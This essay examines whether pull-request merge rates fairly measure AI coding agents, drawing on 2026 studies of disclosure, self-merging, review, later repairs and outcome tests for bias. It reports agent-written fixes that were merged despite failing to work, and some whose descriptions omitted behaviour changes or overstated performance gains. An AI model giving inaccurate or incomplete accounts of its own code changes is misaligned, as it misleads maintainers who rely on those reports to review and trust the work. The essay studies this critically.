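Attitudes to AI can push merge rates in either direction. Maintainers who ban or distrust AI, or close its pull requests unread, push agents' merge rates below what the quality of their patches would justify, while developers who merge their own agents' work unread inflate them. In a study of infrastructure code, pull requests openly made by agents were merged about 10 percentage points less often than human ones in the same repositories. The gap was about 4 points when only the commits showed that an agent was involved. Nobody knows how much of either gap comes from attitudes, because the patches may also have differed in quality.

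Whether a patch merges depends on which project it is sent to, whether that project allows AI, whether the contributor discloses AI use, whether a person reviews the patch, and whether it is then judged good enough. A merge rate combines all five factors, and attitudes to AI can affect each of them.

### What a merge rate measures

Call a patch fit if a careful maintainer who knew the project would want to merge it. If maintainers close everything they don't judge on merit, then

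merge rate = share judged on merit × [fit share × P(merge if fit) + unfit share × P(merge if unfit)]

where P stands for probability. Suppose that 60% of the patches people send are fit, and that maintainers merge 90% of the fit patches they judge and 10% of the unfit ones. They judge 90% of human pull requests on merit and close the rest for other reasons, such as a lack of time. The merge rate is 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 52.2%.

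Now suppose AI patches are exactly as good, but 15% go to projects that ban AI, and maintainers elsewhere judge only 70% of the rest on merit. The share judged on merit falls to 0.85 × 0.7 = 59.5%, and the merge rate falls to 34.5%. The AI patches appear much worse, though the maintainers who judged them on merit applied the same standard.

Lenient maintainers can reverse the result. Suppose only 40% of AI patches are fit to merge, but they go to maintainers who judge them all and merge 98% of the fit ones and 50% of the unfit ones. The AI merge rate is then 69.2%, well above the human rate, although the AI patches are worse and 43% of the merged ones are unfit.

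A researcher who sees only the merge rates might assume that maintainers treat every patch as they treat human-written ones, and estimate from those rates the share of patches that are fit to merge. The last row of the table shows the result.

| | Human patches | Equally good AI patches | Worse AI patches, lenient repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Judged on merit | 90% | 59.5% | 100% |
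| Chance of merging if fit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Chance of merging if unfit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Merge rate | 52.2% | 34.5% | 69.2% |
| Fit share the researcher would infer | 60% | 35% | 84% |

Leniency also makes a merge rate less sensitive to quality. If the fit share rises by 10 points, the merge rate rises by 7.2 points under the human conditions but by only 4.8 in the lenient repositories. If a developer merges all of an agent's contributions, the rate is 100% regardless of their quality.

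### Which projects get the pull requests

Agents' pull requests don't go to a random selection of projects. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. All of them changed infrastructure code, the configuration files that set up servers, networks and access rights.

The researchers called an agent "disclosed" if its own account opened the pull request or the pull request carried its signature. They called it "silent" if a developer or an ordinary bot opened the pull request and only the commits showed a trace of the agent. The table gives the difference from the human merge rate, which was 78.9%.

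| | Silent agents | Disclosed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rate | 87.4% | 76.3% |
| Difference from people | +8.5 points | −2.6 points |
| After adjusting for size, tool and month | +6.2 points | −4.2 points |
| After also comparing within repositories | −4.0 points | −10.4 points |

Silent agents' pull requests are merged more often than people's overall, but less often when the two are compared within the same repository. The main reason for the difference is that developers use silent agents in projects that merge most pull requests. People's pull requests were merged 86.2% of the time in repositories that had silent-agent work and 75.6% of the time elsewhere.

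Leaving out projects that ban AI also distorts merge rates. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that AIDev naturally excludes repositories that prohibit AI pull requests. *AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset of merge conflicts built on AIDev, also warns that AIDev may over-represent projects that actively adopt AI tools. In the invented example, dropping the projects with bans would raise the AI merge rate from 34.5% to 40.6% without any patch getting better.

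A study of code quality should leave out contributions refused under a ban on AI, because the refusal is not evidence about the code. A study of judgment might keep them if the agent could have read the ban.

### How disclosure changes the outcome

Some projects ask about AI use so that they can treat AI-assisted contributions differently. Yang and colleagues quote the policy of Spec Kit, a development toolkit, which warns that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". In a project that bans AI contributions, maintainers can reject a disclosed one before anyone reads the code.

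That seems to have happened to Miguel de Icaza, the SwiftTerm maintainer, at the Godot game engine project. He offered Godot a small bug fix, already tested in production, as a trial for the 60 to 80 improvements his team had made to its own copy of the engine. He disclosed the use of AI, and Godot refused the patch under its guidelines. This is only de Icaza's account, and it doesn't establish that Godot would have merged the same patch from someone who didn't disclose using AI.

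De Icaza argues that such rules penalise honest contributors and nudge others to pretend they typed every character by hand. The team now keeps useful patches to itself, so they won't appear in Godot's merge rate. If careful teams hold back while careless contributors keep submitting, the AI work that a project receives will be worse than AI work in general.

Hidden AI use also puts AI patches in the human comparison group. Suppose a project bans AI contributions and merges 58% of the patches it believes are human. It receives 100 human patches and 100 equally good AI patches, 50 of which are disclosed as AI. The project merges 58 of the human patches, 29 of the 50 hidden AI patches and none of the 50 disclosed ones. A researcher who relies on disclosure would report merge rates of 58% for people and 0% for AI, but the true rate for AI is 29%.

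Hidden AI use can also make the gap between AI and human merge rates look smaller than it is. If the hidden AI patches were worse than the human ones, counting them as human would lower the human merge rate. Barrak and colleagues expect undetected AI use to bias their own comparisons in this direction.

The number of contributors who hide their use of AI is unknown. In the slop sample that Raskin and colleagues collected, contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9% of pull requests, and only after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. But the sample contains only work that annoyed a maintainer, so it can't represent contributors in general.

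### Do maintainers penalise visible agents?

Barrak and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of the effect of visible authorship. Within repositories, disclosed agents' merge rate was about six percentage points lower than silent agents'. The gap was about the same in a more carefully screened sample, where disclosed agents trailed people by 8.4 points and silent agents trailed them by 2.1. Adjusting for the type of change did not alter the gap.

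Some of those six points may reflect supervision instead of prejudice. A developer who submits an agent's commits has usually had a chance to test them and discard the bad ones, but commits in a pull request the agent opens itself may not have had that check. Copilot's work merged 86.6% of the time when a developer submitted it and 70.3% when Copilot opened the pull request. Claude's rate was 88% to 90% either way, which is hard to explain if maintainers simply dislike visible agents. "Silent" agents weren't fully hidden, since a maintainer who opened the commits could often see a line crediting the agent.

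The reasons maintainers gave also offer little evidence of hostility. Barrak and colleagues read 60 refused agent pull requests, chosen from the kinds of change where agents did worst. Only 4 refusals explicitly concerned AI-generated work, and all 4 involved disclosed agents. Another 27 had no recorded reason.

An independent measure of quality would help to separate prejudice from bad code. The researchers used a narrow one, checking 2,645 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same repositories for six configuration choices that tend to waste resources, such as oversized servers. About 10% of the pull requests in each group introduced at least one. The rate was 15.1% for disclosed agents and 13.1% for the matched human work, but with only 351 pairs that difference could be chance. Similar results on six kinds of waste don't show that the code was equally good overall.

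Randomised experiments are better suited to isolating the effect of a label. The experiments described earlier had results ranging from no detectable penalty to a clear one, but none involved volunteers making real merge decisions.

### Mislabelled authorship

The records that researchers rely on are often wrong, even when nobody means to hide AI use. AIDev includes 6,618 pull requests labelled as human for comparison. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* checked them and removed 1,044, or 16%, because bots or AI agents had written them.

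The traces that identify an agent are easy to lose. According to *AgenTag* (2026), AIDev identifies Claude Code by a line that the tool adds to its commits. If the developer deletes that line, nothing marks the pull request as Claude's. The Requests library requires contributors to delete such lines, so people who follow its rules make their AI work look human. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) explains that a project may also accidentally lose the credit to an AI co-author when it combines a pull request's commits into one before merging.

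*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem* (2026) describes an extreme case, a mathematics project in which language models generated all 2,778 commits in the repository. Of these, 1,990 (72%) are under human accounts with no mention of an agent. Early in the project, the agents ran on developers' computers and used the developers' Git credentials.

Different search methods also find different agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. Looking up bot accounts alone found only 3.3% of the Claude Code commits that the study's combined methods found. A survey based on pull requests would miss 79% of the projects where commits revealed Claude Code, while one based on commits would miss almost every project that used Codex. A merge rate for "AI agents" therefore often covers only the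 agents that the researchers' method could detect.

### Merges that nobody reviewed

A merge is often just a developer accepting the output of their own agent, but the formula counts it as a verdict on the patch. Yoshioka and colleagues found that submitters had themselves merged 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests in AIDev, compared with 57.6% of the human ones.

In the study's statistical model, the odds of merging were 5,419 times higher for an agent's pull request if the same person submitted and handled it. A ratio that large probably means the variable partly restates the outcome, since an unmerged pull request has no merger who could also be its submitter. The simple percentages are more trustworthy.

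*Merged, Not Measured*, a study of agents' performance fixes by Qi and colleagues, gives the clearest picture of these merges. Developers who used Codex, Cursor or Claude Code usually opened the pull request from their own account, and merged 81% to 95% of the accepted ones themselves, depending on the agent. Of 306 such merges, 209 took less than an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no comment from a person.

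The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio library, merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was meant to save the data behind a sound's frequency display so that zooming would not recalculate it. The code compares a new field with the current audio but never stores anything in that field, so the comparison always fails and the program recalculates the data every time it draws decoded audio. The fix still counts as a success in a merge rate.

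A silent merge isn't proof that nobody looked, but an outsider can't distinguish a careful private check from none.

It is also unclear how common unreviewed merges are now. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as the share for human pull requests. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports 44.3% for 230 merged pull requests from May and June 2026. Different definitions could explain much of the disagreement. Amplifying doesn't count a review by the pull request's author, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent.

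Amplifying's figures for individual agents show how misleading a high merge rate can be.

| Agent | Merge rate | Merged ones reviewed by another person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 91.5% | 33.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 87.1% | 38.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Cursor | 66.4% | 87.5% |
| Devin | 61.3% | 41.7% |
| Jules | 43.3% | 37.5% |

Claude Code has the highest merge rate and the least review, while Cursor has the most review and a middling merge rate. These figures aren't enough to conclude that Claude Code writes better patches than Cursor. Less review doesn't consistently go with a higher merge rate, since Jules has little review and the lowest merge rate. The two columns also cover different samples, and the review figures are based on a few dozen pull requests per agent.

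Reviews by AI also make merge rates harder to interpret. In AIDev repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 71.1% of the agents' pull requests were reviewed, compared with 65.5% of the people's. But 58% of the reviewed agent pull requests had reviews only from AI. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged 45.2% of the time when only AI reviewed them and 68.4% when only people did. The AI reviewers may have been unhelpful, as the paper argues, or people may have ignored the pull requests they didn't want.

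### The repository's record matters more than the patch

Qi and colleagues' study is the best available evidence on what drives decisions about agents' work, though it covers only pull requests that fix performance problems. They selected 1,262 of these, in 582 repositories, from 71,677 agent pull requests. By October 2025, maintainers or owners had closed 1,105 of them, merging 57% of those.

For each fix, the researchers calculated how many of the repository's earlier decisions on agents' pull requests were merges. They counted only decisions made before the fix was opened, so its outcome could not affect the record used to predict that outcome.

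| Share of earlier agent pull requests merged | Fixes | Fixes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 165 | 33% |
| 40% to about 90% | 521 | 57% |
| Over about 90% | 255 | 84% |

The pattern remained after adjustment for the agent, the size and content of the fix, its description and several other factors. A record 10 points higher went with about 30% higher odds of merging. Repositories merged 37% of fixes from an agent they had never dealt with and 70% from one whose work they had merged at least 20 times.

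Features of the patch that ought to matter made little difference. Fixes that changed tests merged 55% of the time, compared with 58% for other fixes. The type of inefficiency being fixed didn't matter either, and fixes that came with a measurement were slightly less likely to merge.

The content of a patch did have some influence on whether it was merged. Merged fixes tended to replace code, while rejected ones more often added to it. Deleted lines made up 26% of the changed lines in a typical merged fix and 15% in a typical rejected one, and the difference also appeared when comparing fixes within the same repository. One rejected Copilot fix added a caching service to the coding tool GitButler to avoid looking up a user's name repeatedly. Only 13 of its 188 changed lines were deletions, and the maintainer closed it because the project already had a suitable cache.

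In another test, the researchers gave a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. Without seeing the outcomes, the model chose which fix in each pair it would merge, and it picked the merged one 33 times. This suggests that merit affects decisions within a repository. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because reviewers may have improved the merged fixes before the model saw them, and the model may have seen the public outcomes in training.

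### Bias or local knowledge?

A rise from 33% to 84% could come entirely from attitudes to AI, or entirely from differences in patch quality, because agents may do better work in some projects than in others.

In the invented example, a fit patch has a 0.9 chance of being merged and an unfit one has a 0.1 chance. If every repository judges every patch, a merge rate of 84% means that about 93% of the patches are fit, and a rate of 33% means that about 29% are. But 93% could be fit everywhere, with the less welcoming repositories merging only 33% because they judge 39% of the patches on merit and close the rest without judging them. Both cases give the same merge rates, so we can't tell from them which is true.

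There are good reasons to expect agents to do better on some projects than on others. Content projects such as websites merged 69% of the fixes, compared with 51% for programming language projects and 40% for build tools. A mistake in a compiler can break every program it compiles, and a compiler may also be harder for an agent to understand. A maintainer who has seen agents fail on a project a dozen times has some evidence of how well they do there. Developers who get good results from an agent will also keep using it and learn which jobs to give it.

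Past refusals can also perpetuate a prejudice. If a maintainer turned down the first few agent patches without reading them, the poor record would seem to justify turning down the next. The proportion of deleted lines predicted the outcome in the middle group of repositories but did not detectably predict it in the least welcoming group. This is what we would expect if maintainers there often decide without reading, but that group had only 165 fixes, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

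Among repositories that merged over 90% of agents' pull requests, counting later decisions too, 97% of the merged Codex fixes had no third-party review. Many of these merges were developers accepting their own agents' work, which helps explain the high rates. The merges are evidence that the developers trusted their agents, whether or not that trust was justified.

Qi and colleagues ran the code for 30 merged fixes, which shows whether that trust was justified. Of these, 18 made a real improvement that matched any figure claimed for them, 3 fell short of the claimed figure, and 9 had no significant benefit or made the program slower.

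The researchers warn against comparing this result with that of the rejected fixes they re-ran, of which only 6 of 23 held up, and concluding that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones. The two tests were different. The merged fixes got 12 runs at each of three sizes, while the rejected ones got only three runs. The researchers also chose the merged fixes because they changed a test and were practical to run, rather than because they reported a measurement, and only 10 claimed a specific improvement.

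The merged fixes still show that a merge is weak evidence of quality. Besides the 12 that didn't fully deliver, 14 of the 30 changed the program's behaviour in a way their descriptions didn't mention. One, in the Java library java-util, searched large collections 4.8 times faster but failed to find a key added in descending order. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests supplied with the fixes ran on the old code, they passed there too, so they couldn't have shown a reviewer that the fix worked. The sample favoured small fixes whose benefits easily disappear, so the failure rate may be lower for merged fixes in general.

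### The same two lines, twice

At crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, two contributors proposed the same change. Devin opened a pull request to delete two lines of code that, according to its description, duplicated results in the text sent to a language model. Two minutes later a maintainer's account posted a comment that began "This review was made by a crew of AI Agents". Nobody approved the change, and after eight days Devin closed the pull request for inactivity. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the request within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

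The quality of the code can't explain the different outcomes. Prejudice might, but the outcomes might also differ because the developer was around to ask for a review and could merge the change without help. The maintainers may also have become more aware of the bug in the intervening weeks.

Qi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in all the pull requests opened in five repositories, including crewAI, between January and June 2025. Almost all the agents' work there came from Devin.

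| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,059 | 953 |
| Approved by someone else | 35% | 53% |
| Merged if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Approved pull requests merged at almost the same rate whether Devin or a person wrote them. Much of the gap between the overall rates, 41% for Devin and 80% for people, arose because people could merge their own work without approval and Devin could not. These self-merges account for 88% of the unapproved human merges. At Airbyte, a data-transfer tool, other people approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests, but 152 were merged.

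The approval rates are a fairer comparison, and agents still trailed humans by 18 percentage points. That gap could reflect worse code or less trust. Reviewers may also have overlooked agents' submissions, since a human author can remind a colleague to look.

### Older bots had low merge rates too

Bots' pull requests were merged less often than people's even before coding agents existed. Qi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wyrich and others in which 37% of bots' pull requests were merged, compared with 73% of people's. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) found that projects around Galaxy, a system for running scientific workflows, merged 88.7% of pull requests from people, 68.6% from Dependabot, which proposes updates to the software a project depends on, and 63.7% from other bots.

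Much of this has nothing to do with hostility. If Dependabot proposes version 2.1 of a library and version 2.2 comes out a week later, it makes sense to close the older request. Barrak and colleagues estimate that 69.6% of the unmerged bot requests in their data had been superseded in this way. *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (2020), a small study, found that a development team was no more critical of the bot than of colleagues. The team rejected none of the bot's 14 pull requests, though it left some open. But it had agreed to work with the bot, unlike a volunteer who gets a patch from a stranger's agent.

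Human merge rates can also be misleading because people open some pull requests only to test a configuration or show a colleague an idea. Barrak and colleagues estimate that 28.7% of the unmerged human pull requests were never meant to merge, compared with 3.4% for silent agents and 0.6% for disclosed ones. If that share applied to all the unmerged human requests in the study, excluding the ones never meant to merge would raise the human merge rate from 78.9% to about 84%. The plausible range for the 28.7% estimate is about 15% to 43%.

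### Why studies of the same data disagree

Studies based on AIDev often reach different conclusions about agents because they differ in what they count, whom they compare and what they hold constant.

How a study treats open pull requests can alone change its merge rate considerably. Qi and colleagues excluded them and got a rate of 57%. If they had counted their 157 open fixes as unmerged, as Yoshioka and colleagues did with open pull requests in their own study, the rate would have been 50%.

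Merge rate comparisons also depend on which human pull requests are used. Yoshioka and colleagues used all 6,618 supposedly human pull requests, including those that other researchers later attributed to bots and AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used only Python projects and drew its human sample from the same repositories and three-month periods as the agents' work. Matching the samples this way removes some differences between projects, but the results may not apply to other languages.

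Averages across agents can create patterns that don't exist for any one agent. In Qi and colleagues' data, descriptions were typically 271 words long for rejected fixes and 97 for merged ones, but length made no detectable difference for Copilot, Codex or Devin separately. Codex writes about 40 words and has its fixes merged often, while Copilot and Devin write 250 to 400 words and have theirs merged less often. The overall gap therefore isn't good evidence that maintainers reject AI fixes for being wordy. A study of AIDev that doesn't separate the agents may mostly be comparing Codex with everything else.

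Whether AI-assisted pull requests merge more or less often than purely human ones can depend on the contributor's position in the project. *On Autopilot?* (2026) sorted contributors by code ownership, roughly how much of the code was already theirs. Among the biggest owners, 89.7% of purely human pull requests merged, compared with 73.2% of AI-assisted ones. Among contributors who owned none of the code, the rates were 78.4% for purely human work and 84.8% for AI-assisted work. The overall difference therefore depends on how many contributors of each kind a researcher samples.

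## Do merged AI changes hold up afterwards?

Merged AI code lasts about as long as merged human code, but two 2026 studies found that it needed bug fixes about 1.5 times as often. The research so far doesn't show whether maintainers judge AI patches by a fair standard, because how well merged patches hold up depends on both how strict the maintainers were and how good the agents are.

Later outcomes are still a useful check on the reviewer. A merge records only what a maintainer thought of a patch. If the patch then breaks the build, needs repair or has to be removed, the maintainer was wrong to accept it, whatever anyone thought of its author. Later edits to the code are weaker evidence of a fault, because people often change sound code to add features. A revert, which undoes an earlier change, is a stronger sign. But maintainers decide what to revert, and their attitudes to AI could affect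 that decision too.

### Repairs and reverts

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code merged into 182 open source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. For each added line, they recorded whether a later commit changed or deleted it and what that commit was for. They used a hazard ratio to compare agents' lines with people's in the same repository. A ratio of 1.5 means that if 10 in every 10,000 untouched human lines change on a given day, 15 in every 10,000 untouched agent lines do.

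The ratio for changes of any kind was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so there was no detectable difference between agents' code and people's. For bug fixes, the ratio was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The ratio for reverts was 1.42, but the interval (0.57 to 3.54) is too wide to support a conclusion.

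Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, measured how often whole pull requests in AIDev were later repaired. They counted a later pull request as a repair if it merged within 30 days, edited one of the same files and fixed something the original had introduced. A language model judged whether the last condition was met, and about 90% of the fixes it reported were real. Of 2,012 merged agent pull requests, 3.68% were repaired, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of repair were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (1.10 to 2.39).

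Some of this difference may come from how people use agents. The agent that wrote the code also made the repair in 69.6% of repairs to agents' work, and a developer who does a job in several quick pull requests will produce more follow-up fixes than one who finishes it before opening a pull request. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, read 20 of Devin's changes to its own merged code and judged that 14 were part of the original work rather than later maintenance.

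*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for reverts in the 90 days after a merge. It found them for 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's, while the other three agents did not differ detectably from people. These figures are weak evidence because the search counted any revert-style commit to the file that the pull request had changed most, and that commit may have undone somebody else's work. Also, at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex pull requests came from repositories with no human pull requests in the comparison, and those projects may revert less in general.

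### How one large pull request can change the result

Studies differ on how long merged code survives, partly because they count different things. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked, through the end of 2025, the lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 AIDev repositories. Agents' lines were changed later than people's when each pull request was weighted equally (a hazard ratio of 0.83), but there was no significant difference when each line was weighted equally.

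Suppose, for example, that an agent and a group of people each have ten merged pull requests, with 10,000 added lines in total.

| | Lines added | Lines later changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's one large pull request | 9,100 | 455 (5%) |
| Agent's nine small ones, 100 lines each | 900 | 360 (40%) |
| People's ten, 1,000 lines each | 10,000 | 2,500 (25%) |

About 8% of the agent's lines changed (815 of 10,000), so by this measure its code seems three times as durable as people's. Averaging the share changed in each pull request instead gives (5% + 9 × 40%) / 10 = 36.5%, which makes its code seem less durable than people's. Both calculations are correct, but the second is more relevant to whether merge decisions were sound, because a maintainer makes one decision per pull request.

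One Devin pull request to pdfme, a library for producing PDF files, added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the study. Only 4.8% of those lines later changed. In the November paper, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab report a hazard ratio for Devin of 0.90 when each line has equal weight, 1.19 when each pull request does, and 1.56 when each block of consecutive lines does. Leaving out the pdfme pull request raises the line-weighted ratio from 0.90 to 1.42, though neither figure differs significantly from 1.

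The researchers analysed the same code in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to follow a line when its file moves and whether to compare code only within repositories.

| Code from | Survived longer than people's | No detectable difference | Changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | 24 analyses | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

These counts allow for lines in the same repository often changing together, for example when someone reformats a file. Treating each line as independent evidence makes chance differences look significant. Of the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with people's across all repositories, it would have raised the number finding that Devin's changed sooner from 3 to 15. The lack of a detectable difference for Devin doesn't show that its code lasts as long as people's. Only 31 repositories contained both, so a comparison within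 repositories could reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more.

The result for the other four agents is more consistent, but it comes mainly from Copilot. In repositories with code from both Copilot and people, Copilot's lines were about a third less likely than people's to change at any given time.

The same paper also casts some doubt on the extra bug fixes that Xia and Miller found. When the researchers applied a similar method to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 if they identified fixes mainly with keyword rules and 1.37 if they used mainly language models. Neither result was significant. Xia and Miller also relied mainly on rules, but their rules matched a person's labels much better, and their data include newer agents. A higher rate of bug fixes therefore remains plausible, especially since the study of whole pull requests also found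 one, but its size is uncertain.

### Quality problems and broken builds

A merged patch can also contain faults that nobody has fixed yet. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube, a tool that scans code for likely problems, on Python projects before and after each of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. All 1,190 new problems came from 190 of the fixes (16%). The share of fixes that introduced at least one problem ranged from 13.2% for Codex to 53.3% for Claude Code, though Claude Code's figure is based on only 15 fixes, 8 of which introduced problems. Most of the differences between agents disappeared after the researchers accounted for the size of the changes.

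About 89% of the problems were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. The most common was repeating the same piece of text instead of storing it once. Only 48 were classed as bugs, but some were serious, such as calling a function with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program. Agents' bug fixes can therefore pass review with new faults in them. The study included no human fixes, so it can't show whether people's fixes are any better.

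Studies comparing agents' code with people's have had conflicting results on security. Xia and Miller found that agents' commits introduced 14% more security warnings per line of source code than people's. Kraishan used older data and a simpler search, and found risky patterns in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's.

AI-assisted changes did better in *State of Merge Queues* (Danjou, 2026), a report from Mergify, a company that sells merge queues. A merge queue tests approved changes against the latest code before adding them to the main branch, the shared version everyone works from. According to the report, 1.9% of AI-assisted pull requests "broke main", compared with 4.4% of the others. The AI-assisted ones were larger on average, and they had the lower rate in 21 of the 27 repositories where the rates differed.

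The figures count pull requests in batches that failed in the queue, which caught the problems before they reached the main branch. In private code, a failed batch held about six pull requests on average, and any of them could have caused the failure. Mergify recognises AI use only from traces in commits, mostly those left by Claude Code, so some AI-assisted work is counted in the other group.

The report also mostly covers company code. The failure rate was 5.1% for private projects and 1.1% for open source, so the 4.4% rate for work without AI traces must come largely from private projects. Autonomous agents wrote only a few hundred of the 153,000 merged changes behind the detailed figures. Mergify has a commercial reason to emphasise broken builds, but no obvious reason to make AI look good.

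Danjou advises teams to stop reviewing AI-assisted code more strictly than other code, since it fails less often. But the stricter review may be why it fails less often, in which case relaxing the review would remove the advantage.

### How good survival can be a sign of bias

The same ambiguity arises in lending. The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for discrimination by looking at what happens after a decision. If a bank lends to members of one group only when they are exceptionally creditworthy, those borrowers will repay more often than others. Similarly, if maintainers merge only outstanding AI patches, they should hold up better than people's merged patches, so a better record for AI patches could be evidence of bias against AI.

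It could also have an innocent explanation. Suppose a maintainer can estimate each patch's chance of holding up and merges those with at least a 75% chance. Suppose also that a third of people's patches have a 95% chance, a third 80% and a third 60%. The table compares people's patches with three possible sets of AI patches.

| Patches | Chance needed to merge | Share merged | Merged patches that hold up |
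|---|---|---|---|
| People's | 75% | 67% | 87.5% |
| AI, same mix as people's | 90% | 33% | 95% |
| AI, two-thirds at 95% and one-third at 80% | 75% | 100% | 90% |
| AI, half at 95% and half at 30% | 75% | 50% | 95% |

Merged AI patches hold up better than people's in all three cases, but the maintainer applies a double standard only when the AI patches have the same mix as people's. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this problem can make the results of Becker's test misleading in practice.

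Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a stricter test, which finds discrimination only if a group has both a lower acceptance rate and better outcomes. The test correctly finds no discrimination by the maintainer who merges every AI patch, but it would still wrongly find it by the one whose AI patches are either excellent or hopeless.

Gaebler and Goel prove that the stricter test is reliable under one condition. As patches' chance of holding up increases, the share written by AI must either never fall or never rise. The excellent-or-hopeless mix breaks this condition because AI wrote all the patches with a 30% chance, none of those with a 60% or 80% chance, and some of those with a 95% chance. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and policing. Nobody seems to have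 checked it for code, and it could fail if agents tend either to solve a task cleanly or to misunderstand it completely.

A valid test of merge decisions would also need:

- merge rates and later outcomes for AI and human patches sent to the same projects
- an outcome that reflects faults in the patch and that maintainers' attitudes to AI can't influence
- decisions made by someone other than the patch's author
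- patches that reviewers had not repaired before merging them.

No study meets all these conditions. Submitters often merged agents' pull requests themselves, so there was no independent reviewer whose standard could be tested. Even with suitable data, a small bias could go unnoticed, because the most informative patches are those a maintainer only just accepted. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) points out that researchers usually can't tell which cases were that close.

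Kraishan's data allow a rough version of the stricter test because they include both the number of merged pull requests and signs of later reverts.

| Author | Share merged | Merged ones followed by a revert |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 11.5% |
| Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |

No agent has both a lower merge rate than people and a clearly lower revert rate. Codex's changes were merged more often than people's and followed by fewer reverts, while Devin's were merged less often and followed by more. When the two rates differ from people's in opposite directions, the test can't establish whether maintainers favour people or agents.

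Copilot's pull requests are merged least often, and its merged lines last longer than those written by people. Reviewers would produce this pattern if they held Copilot to a higher standard, so Copilot's results come closest to showing bias against it when the outcome is how long merged code lasts rather than whether it is reverted. But reviewers often helped improve Copilot's work before it was merged, which could also explain why it lasts longer.

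Differences in review might also explain some of the extra bug fixes. Xia and Miller found that agents' code changed sooner, relative to people's, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. The hazard ratio was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. Lenient merging could produce this pattern even if the agents were equally good in every project, though projects that skip review may differ in other ways.

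## How can merge decisions be made a fairer test?

Merge decisions would be a fairer test of agents if maintainers who had agreed to take part judged AI and human patches for the same issues without knowing who wrote which. Researchers have used most of the necessary methods separately, but nobody seems to have combined them. A study combining them would need roughly 540 patches and 540 hours of review. Written grading criteria, as in Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, keep a reviewer's feelings about AI out of individual verdicts, but they can turn one maintainer's preferences into a fixed standard.

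### Which remedy removes which distortion

| Remedy | Distortion it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the author | Verdicts based on who wrote the patch | Reviewers may guess from the style |
| Show the label to reviewers chosen at random | Mistaking worse code for bias, or the reverse | Pull requests that maintainers close unread |
| Put human patches in the same queue | Blaming AI for strictness that everyone faces | The human authors may have had more help |
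| Compare within one repository | Agents working mostly in lenient or strict projects | Agents may get different tasks |
| Use several reviewers per patch | One person's taste | Tastes that a whole project shares |
| Code the reasons from a fixed list | Counting refusals over policy or timing as bad code | Reasons that are polite rather than true |
| Rate "correct" and "wanted" separately | Counting good but unneeded code as bad code | Disagreement about what the project needs |
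| Re-run the author's claims | Faults that reviewers miss | Faults that the re-run doesn't exercise |
| Allow a round of feedback | Comparing first drafts with finished work | Reviewers' help improves the author's score |

A study needs both hidden authors and random labels, because the first compares the patches and the second measures the bias.

Deleting a name isn't enough to hide authorship, because the length of a description alone could reveal an agent. Developers who used Claude Code in 2025 typically submitted descriptions six times as long as their own. Researchers can rewrite every description in the same short form, but reviewers then can't judge how well the agent explained its work. A separate group could rate the original descriptions for accuracy.

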